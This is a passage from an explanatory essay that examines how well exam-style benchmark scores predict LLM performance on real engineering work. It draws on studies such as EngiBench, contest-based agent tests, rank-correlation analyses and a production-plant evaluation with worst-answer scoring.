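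Rubrics based on the competitions' own marking schemes award up to ten points for each of four abilities. In the kitchen job, they would look something like this:

- **Information extraction:** picking out the span and the loads from everything the couple say about their house.
- **Domain-specific reasoning:** knowing that a shallow beam may sag too much even if it is strong enough.
- **Multi-objective decision-making:** weighing a heavier beam against a deeper one or a post, and giving reasons.
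- **Uncertainty handling:** allowing for foundations that nobody has inspected.

GPT-4.1 scored highest, averaging 7.1, and 7.0 after rewording. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 6.8 and 6.7, and the weakest model scored 3.2. The human reference was 8.73 on the original problems and 8.74 on the reworded ones. Models did best at extracting information and worst at domain-specific reasoning and uncertainty, while human scores were about even across all four skills. Two language models marked the answers first, and people reviewed the marks, so small differences between models mean little.

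Rewording changed the models' average score by only 0.03 points, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of no contamination. But rewording at this level kept all the numbers and the logic, so a model trained on the winning entries for the sheep farm problem, many of which are public, would probably still recognise it.

Models that did well on Levels 1 and 2 generally did well on Level 3 too, a correlation Zhou and colleagues describe as clear and positive. This is expected, since the 16 models range from small, cheap ones to the best of early 2025, and stronger models tend to do better at most tasks. Among models of similar standing, exam-type scores were a weaker guide to Level 3 performance. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got more than 80% on Level 2, but Gemini scored 6.2 on Level 3, almost a point below GPT-4.1 and also below the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

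Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the clearest exception. It did well on the structured problems but scored only 3.8 on the open ones, less than Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed more than half of Level 2. In one case that the researchers examined, it got zero for multi-objective decision-making because its answer contained no analysis of trade-offs. GPT-4.1 compared the alternatives and got 7.5. Llama 4 may have been unable to make the comparison, or it may have left it out because the prompt didn't explicitly ask for it. An employer might forgive the second failure more readily, since a better prompt could fix it, but engineers have to consider trade-offs without being told to.

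The human reference sets a high standard because it comes from award-winning entries on the original problems and from top-performing students' solutions on the reworded ones. Contest teams also have days to work on a problem. GPT-4.1 scores 1.6 points below this reference, but an ordinary engineer with only an afternoon might well score below 8.7 too.

### Whether setting up the problem is the hard part

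If exam writers do most of the work of formulating a problem, then hiding a known exam problem inside a story should make it harder. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with problems from MATH-500 and the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One version kept the mathematics the same but turned variables into things like components of an energy system. Another also hid some of the numbers. For example, instead of stating that there are 25 indicator lights, a problem might say that there are exactly 300 different pairs of lights.

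On the AIME problems, the 15 commercial models scored 13 percentage points lower on average when the problem was rewritten as a story, and 20 points lower when the solver also had to work out some of the original numbers from the story. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 fell from 90% to 80% with the plain story and 67% with the hidden numbers. There are only 30 of these problems, so the first drop amounts to three problems. The plain story is the fairer test of reading because hiding numbers adds extra calculation.

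About 80% of the errors that Cao and colleagues analysed came from setting up the wrong mathematical problem. But they looked only at cases in which the same model had solved the original, so the model had already shown that it could do the mathematics. Some of the stories are also awkwardly worded. One says that the time a gear takes to turn once "must not exceed six rotations per minute", which might lead a careful person to ask what the author meant. The solver is supposed to conclude that a rotation takes at least ten seconds.

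A separate measurement avoids the selection problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to state only the mathematical problem behind each story, it was right 81% of the time. It found the correct answer in 83% of those cases. GPT-5 was therefore about as likely to fail at setting up a problem as at solving one it had set up correctly.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave models 97 problems from a Chinese modelling contest for postgraduates and scored each stage out of ten. Models came close to experts at identifying and formulating the problem. Their scores were about 4 to 6 for making assumptions, building the model and solving it, and typically 2 to 3 for writing the code and checking the results. Larger models were better at the early stages but hardly any better at the late ones. Often the code didn't run, or the solution couldn't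 be checked because steps were missing.

Differences in method help reconcile the two results. Cao and colleagues counted a formulation as correct only if it was equivalent to the original problem, whereas a contest problem has no single original to recover, so a sensible formulation earns the marks. Liu and colleagues also divided each problem into subtasks before the models saw it, and experts checked the division. In one radar problem, the first subtask was to convert the measurements to common coordinates, work out their uncertainty and mark the outliers. The models therefore didn't have to decide to take these steps, which is much of what an engineer does when formulating the problem.

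An exam sets up the problem, and it also ends before the code has to run and before anyone asks whether the result makes sense.

### The same contests with the models of late 2026

All the models in EngiBench are now old. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested current ones on 18 problems from two of the contests that Zhou and colleagues used, the Chinese undergraduate contest and the international MCM. The models worked as agents and had up to four hours to write and run programs on a computer. They had to submit numbers instead of a report. A program compared these numbers with the values in prizewinning papers. It did not penalise better results, and it gave zero for answers that broke a stated constraint.

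OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 64.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 63.1%, a gap too small to say which is better. Average scores conceal a large difference between the contests. GPT-6 Astra scored 83% on the Chinese problems, which lean towards engineering and usually have a well-defined number as the answer, but 46% on the more open MCM problems. Even with access to a computer, models evidently still do worse on open problems than on defined ones, though they can now do much of the work that Liu and colleagues' models did badly.

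The 46% doesn't mean that the model did less than half as well as a good student team, because an answer could score low without being wrong. Several low scores came from differences of scale. For one problem, some papers reported an index of fish numbers near 1,080, while models used a scale from 0 to 1. On another problem, ten of the eleven prizewinning papers said that momentum exists in tennis and one said it doesn't, so no answer could agree with all of them. On a third, about the speed of a dragon-dance procession, the models disagreed with the winning paper used as the reference. The researchers checked and found that the paper's answer was physically impossible and the models were right.

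Other features of the test may also make the models look more capable than they are. Wu and colleagues cut off internet access so the agents couldn't look up solutions, but the problems date from 2023 to 2025, and the models may have been trained on published solutions. Contest problems are also much better defined than most engineering work. The organizers have already described the situation, supplied the data and made sure that a student team can finish in a few days. A client may have done none of this and may still change the requirements.

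## How well exam scores still predict practical performance

Exam scores can be too high for every model and still show which model is better. This is the strongest defence of exam-derived benchmarks, and the evidence on answer options and reworded problems only partly undermines it. DeepSeek-V4-flash and GPT-5.5 swapped places when Ran and colleagues removed the options, but in EngiBench the models that did well on the exam-type levels generally did well on the open-ended level too.

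Exams also have the advantage of larger samples. A test of 100 practical jobs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a model that completes half of them, so it can't distinguish two models that are five points apart, whereas an exam with 2,500 questions usually can. If both kinds of test rank models in the same order, a buyer who only wants the better of two models might reasonably choose the exam.

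### Level, order and forecast

Suppose a firm tests four models on exam questions and on two kinds of house renovation. All the numbers here are invented:

| Model | Exam questions answered correctly | Beam jobs completed acceptably | Jobs with old drawings completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 31% | 35% |
| C | 80% | 22% | 15% |
| D | 60% | 9% | 5% |

Exam scores overstate practical performance. Model A answers 95% of the questions correctly but completes only 40% of the beam jobs, so an engineer has to check everything it produces. The exam still ranks the models correctly for beam jobs, since both columns run A, B, C, D. It predicts performance poorly on jobs that start from old drawings, where A comes third, perhaps because it can't read faded handwriting. A firm that mostly renovates old houses should buy B.

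The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A *ρ* of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For the exam and the beam jobs, *ρ* is 1. For the exam and the old drawings, the rank differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so *ρ* is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Taking 50 points off every exam score would leave both values unchanged, so even a perfect rank correlation is no evidence that exam scores match the level of practical performance.

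Real scores can differ as much as the invented ones. GPT-5.5 scored 97.6% on Ran and colleagues' textbook problems. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, including architecture and computer-aided design (CAD), it produced work at least as good as a paid professional's in 6.3% of cases. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best, with 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the index's launch. Nobody could have predicted GPT-5.5's freelance result from its textbook score alone, but the gap doesn't measure how much the textbook score overstates ability, because the two tests cover different subjects and matching a professional is a demanding standard.

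### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts the order of models on a coding test almost as well as another coding test does. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a similar pattern in data on 39 models, where all 28 correlations between pairs of eight benchmarks were positive.

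Epoch AI points out two weaknesses in its figures. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and two random orderings of five models would reach a correlation of 0.7 about one time in nine. Some benchmarks also cover models from many different years. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two current models.

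Agreement looks weaker in a larger comparison of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report that benchmarks often rank models differently even when they are meant to test similar skills. Zhang (2026), summarizing the work, gives an average Kendall's τ of 0.52. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree about which model is better for roughly one pair in four.

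Zhang calls this a modest correlation at best, while Epoch AI calls its own result a high degree of agreement. The two results are very close, because τ is normally lower than *ρ* for the same data. If scores are normally distributed, a τ of 0.52 corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.71. A correlation of this size can separate strong models from weak ones, but it leaves a lot of room for error when choosing among the top three.

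Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how well each model's training prepared it for a particular test. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, the rankings agreed much more. This result matters most to a firm that plans to train a model on its own documents, since the differences in preparation remain when a firm uses a model without further training.

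Test format may also explain part of the agreement. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test agreed about as well as rankings on two reasoning tests. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a format had twice as large an effect on how well two benchmarks agreed as sharing a subject (0.28 against 0.14). Tests in which a language model grades free answers formed a separate group. A high correlation between two multiple-choice tests therefore probably overstates how well either would predict performance on an open-ended task. The study left out tasks that need human graders or more than one exchange with the model.

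### Why scores rise together

Whether models will rank in the same order on a new kind of work depends partly on why their scores rise together. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best separates models accounts for about half of the variation in their scores. GPQA Diamond, an exam-type test, had the largest weight, 0.30, and CadEval, a design test, had 0.24. Models that do well on hard science questions therefore tend to do well at CAD too.

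The post offers two explanations. One underlying ability may help with everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. But if the second explanation is right, an exam is a poor guide to any work that developers have not specifically trained their models to do, which may well include checking an old house for load-bearing walls.

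Epoch AI found tentative evidence for the second explanation. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in the scores separated out models that were good at operating computers but weaker at images and advanced mathematics. Most of these were Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. However, the pattern was only borderline significant.

### Predicting the order on practical work

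The most favourable result for exams comes from *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests models as workplace assistants. Its model ranking correlated above 0.9 with those of both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, based on 24 or 31 models. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was only 0.74. On this evidence, exam scores can predict performance on office tasks better than popular votes do.

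In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheap questions could replace an expensive set of real work tasks. They estimate that GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, cost more than $500,000 to write. For less than $1,000 in total, they had a language model play workers in 43 of these occupations and write requests for help. The resulting model rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval. In most comparisons, they agreed with GDPval at least as well as rankings from general benchmarks did, though the differences were not always statistically significant. Because the questions were about the occupations themselves, this supports cheap tests more than it supports exams.

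A test can also cover the wrong subject or use the wrong language for the work. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark rankings with the preferences of people who used the models in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks, including one made from exams, correlated with those preferences at more than 0.80. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average, and some showed large negative correlations, because models that improved in Basque tended to get worse in other languages.

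Even a test named for the relevant skill may add little to a prediction of practical performance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) used 23 models' scores on multiple-choice tests of common sense to predict their performance on eight other tasks. With model size and results on general tests accounted for, the commonsense scores consistently improved predictions for only a few tasks, such as working out what a person with a false belief would do, and were little use for sarcasm. Tests of social common sense also didn't reliably predict social tasks better than they predicted other tasks. Several of the tasks had fewer than 100 items, so the study could have missed small effects. Still, an exam with "engineering" in its title may not predict engineering work any better than a general science exam does.

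### A large engineering test written by a model

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, published by Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues in March 2026, draws a conclusion about practical use. It covers nine fields of engineering, divided into 55 subfields. Each subfield has seven types of question (definition, explanation, calculation, comparison, design, troubleshooting and code) at three levels of difficulty (undergraduate, graduate and professional). There are 50 items for each combination, or 57,750 in total.

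OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers. The researchers then removed duplicates and had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the quality of a random tenth of the rest. They tested seven models on more than 5,000 items. Three smaller models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, scored every response from 1 to 5 against the reference answer, and the final score was the average of the three scores.

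GPT-5 scored highest at 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest at 2.96. GPT-5 scored 0.06 points, or 1.4%, lower on graduate questions than on undergraduate ones, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 10% lower. Design questions were the hardest type for every model. Naser and colleagues conclude that leading models show near-expert performance and can serve as "reliable supplementary tools for engineering reasoning tasks".

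The results support the broad order of the models quite well, because all three judges ranked them consistently and the gap between the leading models and the smallest ones is far too large to be chance. The exact order at the top is less certain. Naser and colleagues argue that mistakes in the reference answers affect all models equally, but a model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5 Mini would gain from them. GPT-5 comes from the same company as GPT-5 Mini and may share some of its tendencies, which could account for part of GPT-5's 0.17-point lead.

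The level of the scores is much harder to defend. No engineers checked the reference answers or took the test, so there is no expert score to compare with a model's. Naser and colleagues estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers contain invented material, because the leading models scored poorly on only that share of items. But this method finds only mistakes that those models don't share. If the reference answer to a beam question covered bending strength but left out sag, and every model did the same, they would all get high marks and the method would miss the omission.

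The small loss on harder questions is also difficult to interpret. GPT-5 Mini was told how difficult to make each question, and nobody measured how hard people found them. The models found professional questions easier than graduate ones. The larger drop for small models suggests that graduate questions are somewhat harder, but GPT-5 Mini also had to answer the questions it wrote, which limits how hard a question with a sound reference answer could be. It is also unclear what the "code" questions cover, because one table defines them as guidance on codes and standards, while the difficulty rubric describes them as writing computer programs.

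Leading models are probably useful to an engineer who checks their work, and Ran and colleagues' carefully verified problems are better evidence for that. Calling the models "reliable" is a stronger claim, which requires knowing how often a model makes a serious mistake on real work and how often the engineer would catch it. Naser and colleagues warn that their prompts may over-represent clean problem statements, and that a high score does not certify a model for high-stakes decisions.

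### Predictive validity in industrial maintenance

In psychology, predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts a later outcome, such as performance in a job. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose a narrower version for AI agents: the correlation between their ranking on the tasks in a benchmark and their ranking on tasks outside it. They argue that buyers should care more about whether a ranking carries over than about the average score, and suggest three tests:

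- **Held-out tasks:** set aside some of the benchmark's tasks at random and see whether the ranking stays the same.
- **Other equipment:** rank the agents on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- **Changed wording:** rephrase the request, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details.

They also propose a score that starts with an agent's average and subtracts penalties for an unstable rank and uneven results. In the June 2026 paper, they do not set the size of the penalties, and they have not yet run the full procedure. They state in advance which results would count against their method, but some of the thresholds are easy to meet. For example, the method has to produce a noticeably different top ten from the one based on average scores, and replacing a single agent would be enough.

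Their main evidence comes from an industrial maintenance competition, which *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. One track tested how well agents planned a task, and the other tested how well they carried out a given plan. Teams developed their entries on 11 public problems, and the organisers then tested the entries on 11 hidden problems about other types of equipment.

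| Track | Entries | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public scores predicted the teams' ranking fairly well but were 11 points too high. In execution, their average was almost exactly right, but they were useless for predicting the ranking. The team with the highest public score fell from 73 to 45, while two others rose from 45 to 64.

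There were only 11 problems, each worth about nine points, so the leader's fall amounts to three problems. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and treats the result as only suggestive. Every team also had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition compared the software that teams built around the model and can't show whether exams rank different models correctly.

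PHMForge, another maintenance benchmark in the same paper, gives more direct evidence about forecasts, using 99 expert-written problems on predicting equipment failures. The success rate was 84% for bearings but 43% for motors, so the overall average would be a poor guide for a plant that mostly runs motors. The rate also fell from 81% to 49% when requests used the vague wording of a machine operator. None of these results come from working plants either, and the researchers have no data on how often operators overrule an agent or whether using one prevents breakdowns.

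### When an exam score is too low

Exams can also understate what a model can do at work, most clearly when they test it without its usual tools. In PHMForge, removing the specialist maintenance tools reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.8% to 25%. It would therefore make little sense to reject a model because it hadn't memorised a manufacturer's table of steel sections.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, and notes that a highly specialised model may score low on it despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a model that only designs circuit boards would make a poor general assistant but might be the best choice for an electronics firm.

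An exam also prevents a model from asking questions or checking its answers with software, both of which it could do at work. A model that is unsure what is above the kitchen can't ask the couple, and one that gets 27.3 cm³ because of a unit error can't run the design through a structural analysis program and see it fail. How much these options help at work depends on whether the model asks or checks without being told to, which an exam score doesn't measure.

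## Questions drawn from a working production plant

Exam writers usually start with a principle and invent a situation to fit it, but a test can also be built from a real situation and cover what an engineer there would need to work out. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with an automated line that foams polyurethane onto panes of glass. Its questions about the line are production-derived tasks, meaning tasks taken from the documents, systems or assignments of working engineers.

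Heesch and colleagues object to two kinds of earlier evaluation. One uses simplified exam material because the answers are easy to check. The other uses ad hoc scenarios, which may be realistic and open-ended but don't systematically cover the skills engineers need. If a model writes a good maintenance plan for an imaginary pump, it's hard to say what else it can do. The researchers therefore began with a list of skills and wrote more than 100 questions to test them.

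### Two factories and five research questions

The plant has three automated cells. The first coats each glass pane with primer to help the plastic stick. The second foams polyurethane onto the pane, and the third trims off the excess and inspects the result. The primer needs time to evaporate and the foam needs time to cure. The inspection result can affect what happens to a pane next, and a fault in one cell may only show up in another.

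The plant, which Heesch and colleagues don't name, is probably the one described in Adsale Plastics Network's *BBG commissions scientific test line for AI-based production automation* (2025). That line, at the German machine builder BBG, finishes car windows using three robots and more than 200 sensors. Its production steps match those in the paper, and the researchers' university is a partner. The researchers also acknowledge funding from a project called EKI, which ETMM's *How self learning automation makes your production more intelligent* connects with the BBG line. If this is the right plant, the machinery is real and full-sized, but it is used mainly for research, whereas an ordinary factory would also have customer orders to fill.

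The second system is a simulated factory with seven stages, from incoming goods through storage and processing to outgoing goods. It has conveyors, mobile robots and robot arms, each with its own settings and ways of failing.

Heesch and colleagues asked five research questions:

- Can a language model form a "world model" of a plant, an internal picture that stays correct as people add to the plant and change it?
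- Can it follow effects through several steps, or between distant parts of a system?
- Can it tell what a design is for, and why the designers made the choices they did?
- Can it reason about chains of events, find faults and write formal models of them?
- Can it predict the next readings in a series of measurements?

The two factories supplied more than 80 questions for the world models, the relations between parts, and the chains of events. Another 20 questions covered the purpose of product designs. The forecasting test used separate data.

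### From a skill to a question

The researchers divided each of the first four research questions into skills they could test separately. To test whether a model keeps a consistent picture of a plant, they described production systems piece by piece, in random order, to make the whole hard to track. They then made small changes and checked after each one whether the model still predicted the system's behaviour correctly. For product designs, the model received a structure of functions and had to infer what the product was for, or judge whether a feature such as an oversized motor made sense.

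The questions and marked answers are in a public repository called Wrenchmark. An invented example shows how such a question can differ from an exam item about the same plant. Suppose foaming takes 120 seconds per pane and trimming takes 90. An exam might ask how many panes the line can finish in an hour. The slower step limits the line's output, so the answer is 3,600/120 = 30.

A question about interdependent variables might add that a worn mould now leaves extra plastic on one pane in five, so these panes need a second trim, and ask what happens to output. Trimming now takes an average of 90 × 1.2 = 108 seconds per pane, which is still less than 120. The line therefore still makes 30 panes an hour, provided panes have somewhere to wait. Output would fall only if more than a third of the panes needed a second trim. A model that can do all the arithmetic might still say that output drops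 if it considers only the trimming cell.

A diagnosis question would instead give the symptoms and ask for the cause. For example, inspection has been sending back more panes since Monday, but the trimming robot is working normally. The model has to identify the mould in the previous cell as the likely cause.

These questions are less open than the kitchen job because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Drawing them from a real plant makes them more likely to concern problems engineers actually have, but the model still doesn't have to find those problems itself.

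### Only the worst answer counts

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Heesch and colleagues asked each question several times. They counted only the least accurate answer because engineering depends on reliability. A wrong or nonsensical answer scored 0, a partly correct answer with the reasoning they would expect of a junior engineer scored 0.5, and a full and accurate analysis, as from a senior engineer, scored 1. The score for each skill is the average over its questions.

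Counting only the worst answer can lower a score considerably. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts are correct with probability *p*ᵏ. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question gets all five of five attempts right with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and all ten of ten with probability 0.35. The paper doesn't state how many attempts each question got, so its scores are hard to compare with those from other evaluations.

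With half marks, the expected worst mark is

½*a*ᵏ + ½*b*ᵏ

where *a* is the probability that an answer earns at least 0.5 and *b* is the probability that it earns 1. Suppose a model gives a senior-level answer 70% of the time, a junior-level answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Its average mark is 0.80, but its expected worst mark over five attempts is ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.7⁵ = 0.38.

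These examples assume that the model is equally likely to get every question right. If it instead always gets nine questions right and always gets the tenth wrong, it is still right 90% of the time, but its worst-answer score is 0.90. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 0.59 is therefore the lowest score to expect from five attempts, and the actual score will usually be higher.

Later tests of AI agents suggest that failures do cluster in particular tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 19.3% of single attempts and succeeded on all five attempts in 13.8% of five-attempt sequences. If every task had the same 19.3% chance of success, agents would have passed almost none of the sequences. But of the 24 tasks that agents passed at least once, they passed only 12 every time, so repeating the test still showed that chance affected many results.

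Researchers who test agents usually use pass^*k* to mean the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls this a pessimistic bound on a model's capabilities, and calls the chance that at least one attempt succeeds an optimistic bound. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58%, but second on tasks solved every time, with 47%.

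A firm that uses a model without checking its work should care more about how models rank on the worst of five or ten answers than on the average. If an engineer reads every answer and can easily spot a bad one, the average is more useful, and the worst answer may be too harsh a standard.

### Results by category

Heesch and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three models they ran on their own computers: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek version was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so its scores are weak evidence of how the much larger original would perform.

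| Skill | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | R1 version | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *World models* | | | | |
| Staying consistent as the system changes | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Not assuming things outside the description | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Consistency between distant parts | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Forming reusable concepts | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| *Relations* | | | | |
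| Inferring causes | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Following changes of state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Interdependent variables | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Effects of replacing a subsystem | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Ordering steps | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| *Design intentions* | | | | |
| Purpose of a product | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Fit for a given use | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
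| Trade-offs | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Reasons for design choices | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recognising absurd designs | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| *Time and cause* | | | | |
| Logical diagnosis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Detecting causes in a description | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Logical fault models | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Physical models | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

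GPT-4o did best on the world-model questions, and this is also the result with the most data behind it. The published averages for these 45 questions fit a division into groups of 16, 9, 10 and 10. If that division is right, GPT-4o's score of 0.95 for consistency between distant parts means it got full marks on nine questions and half a mark on the tenth. This is a strong result because only the worst answers counted. A low score is harder to interpret, since the model might never understand the question or might only occasionally make a mistake.

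The 0.38 on interdependent variables seems inconsistent with the 0.95, since both skills involve effects that spread through a plant. The scores may differ because a model can often identify which parts a change will affect but not work out how temperature, pressure and load will settle when each depends on the others. The trimming example involves the same difficulty on a small scale.

GPT-4o also scored 0.38 on recognising absurd designs. Some of these questions described overpowered motors or function structures that couldn't work. Others described designs that were technically valid but unsuitable for their purpose, and the models mostly failed to flag them. Exams rarely test this skill, because exam writers make sure their questions make sense. If the couple with the kitchen asked for a beam strong enough to carry a train, a model could calculate its size, but an engineer would first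 ask why they needed it.

Heesch and colleagues also noticed that, across the tests, models tended to extend the scenario until the proposal seemed reasonable rather than answer with a plain "no". When the question called for one solution, they offered several. This can be useful to an engineer collecting ideas, but less so to a technician who needs to know which valve to close.

Some of the paper's general conclusions describe the local models better than they describe GPT-4o. The abstract reports that language models struggle significantly with formal modelling. One of the skills behind this claim was writing logical models of how a component behaves both when it works and when it fails. Llama 3.3 scored 0 on this skill, but GPT-4o scored 1.00. The paper also advises against using language models for diagnosis, yet GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 got full marks on logical diagnosis. The researchers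 attribute those marks to the large literature on the subject.

### Forecasting from thirty readings

For the fifth research question, the models had to continue a series of numbers. They received 30 readings as text and predicted the next ten. One dataset simulates three connected tanks with a simple cycle, and the other, ETTh1, contains hourly data from an electricity transformer. The error measure was the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. The best result for each model, whatever the prompt, was:

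| Model | Error on tanks | Error on transformer data |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear (5,000 parameters) | 0.010 | 0.42 |
| LSTM (1 million parameters) | 0.006 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.012 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.032 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| R1 version | 0.94 | 1.40 |

DLinear and LSTM are forecasting programs far smaller than GPT-4o. On the transformer data, GPT-4o's error was three times DLinear's. But the researchers had tuned both small programs for the task, while the language models saw only 30 hourly readings, too few to reveal a weekly or seasonal pattern. The result is a good reason to use DLinear for this job, but weaker evidence that language models can't understand a transformer.

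The researchers also varied the description of the data. On the transformer data, Llama 3.3's error was 1.53 with a short, correct prompt, 1.52 with a detailed description of the system, and 1.47 with a description of the wrong dataset. The R1 version also did slightly better with the wrong description, while Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Heesch and colleagues infer that the models were continuing general cycles rather than using knowledge of the system. That seems plausible, but the differences are small and might be random. On the tank data, adding the system's equations roughly halved GPT-4o's error, from 0.81 to 0.42, so it could make some use of relevant information in the description.

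Newer models still forecast poorly from past numbers alone. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared their errors with the error of a simple rule that repeats the last seasonal pattern, which was set at 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 0.95 and Claude Opus 4.8's was 1.11, while specialised forecasting models had errors of about 0.78 to 0.80. When the language models also received facts about the future, such as when a temporary spike would begin and end, their errors fell to 0.57 and 0.78. These facts came from what actually happened, so a planner with ordinary expectations about next week would probably gain less.

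Language models can even outperform specialised models when they know what will drive the changes. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The models saw how a system had responded to earlier changes in its settings and had to predict its response to another change. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the error of a naive forecast by 72.5%, while the specialised models reduced it by at most 65%. All the models did much worse when the new settings were outside the range they had already seen, and none then reduced the error by more than 50%.

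As a practical workaround, Heesch and colleagues suggest having the language model write a simulation or build a forecasting model instead of predicting the numbers itself.

### Four questions per skill

The study's main weakness is its small size. Each skill under "relations" had four questions, and the scores under "design intentions" are consistent with four as well. Half a mark on one question therefore moves a score by 0.125. GPT-4o's 0.38 could consist of one full mark, one half mark and two zeros, which would give a standard error of about 0.24. The R1 version's 0.63 on the same skill is only one full mark higher, which is too little evidence for choosing a model to check absurd designs.

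The scores of 0.32 and 0.33 for logical fault models are also hard to explain, because a small set of questions marked in half points cannot produce both. One may be a misprint, or the graders may have used finer marks in that category.

Averages over more questions are more reliable. On the 45 world-model questions, GPT-4o scored about 0.91 and the local models between 0.63 and 0.73. On the 20 questions about relations, GPT-4o scored 0.75 and the local models between 0.60 and 0.73. GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller local models is therefore well supported for the world-model questions but doubtful for those about relations.

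The "junior engineer" and "senior engineer" marks are the graders' descriptions of an answer. Heesch and colleagues report no measure of how well graders agreed on them, and they didn't give the questions to any engineers. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model performs like a junior engineer, and it could just as well come from full marks on half the questions and zero on the rest. Senior engineers might also score well below 1 if only their worst answer counted.

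The study can't measure how much an exam would have overstated the four models' ability, because they didn't take one on the same subjects. GPT-4o's average of 0.78 over the 18 skills isn't directly comparable with its score on a well-known exam-derived benchmark. Benchmark scores usually come from one attempt per question, while the study counts only the worst answer, which would account for part of any gap. A fair comparison would need exam questions about the same plants, scored the same way. EngiBench did give exam-type and open-ended problems to the same models, but it also scored the two kinds differently.

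### Confidential plants and later tests

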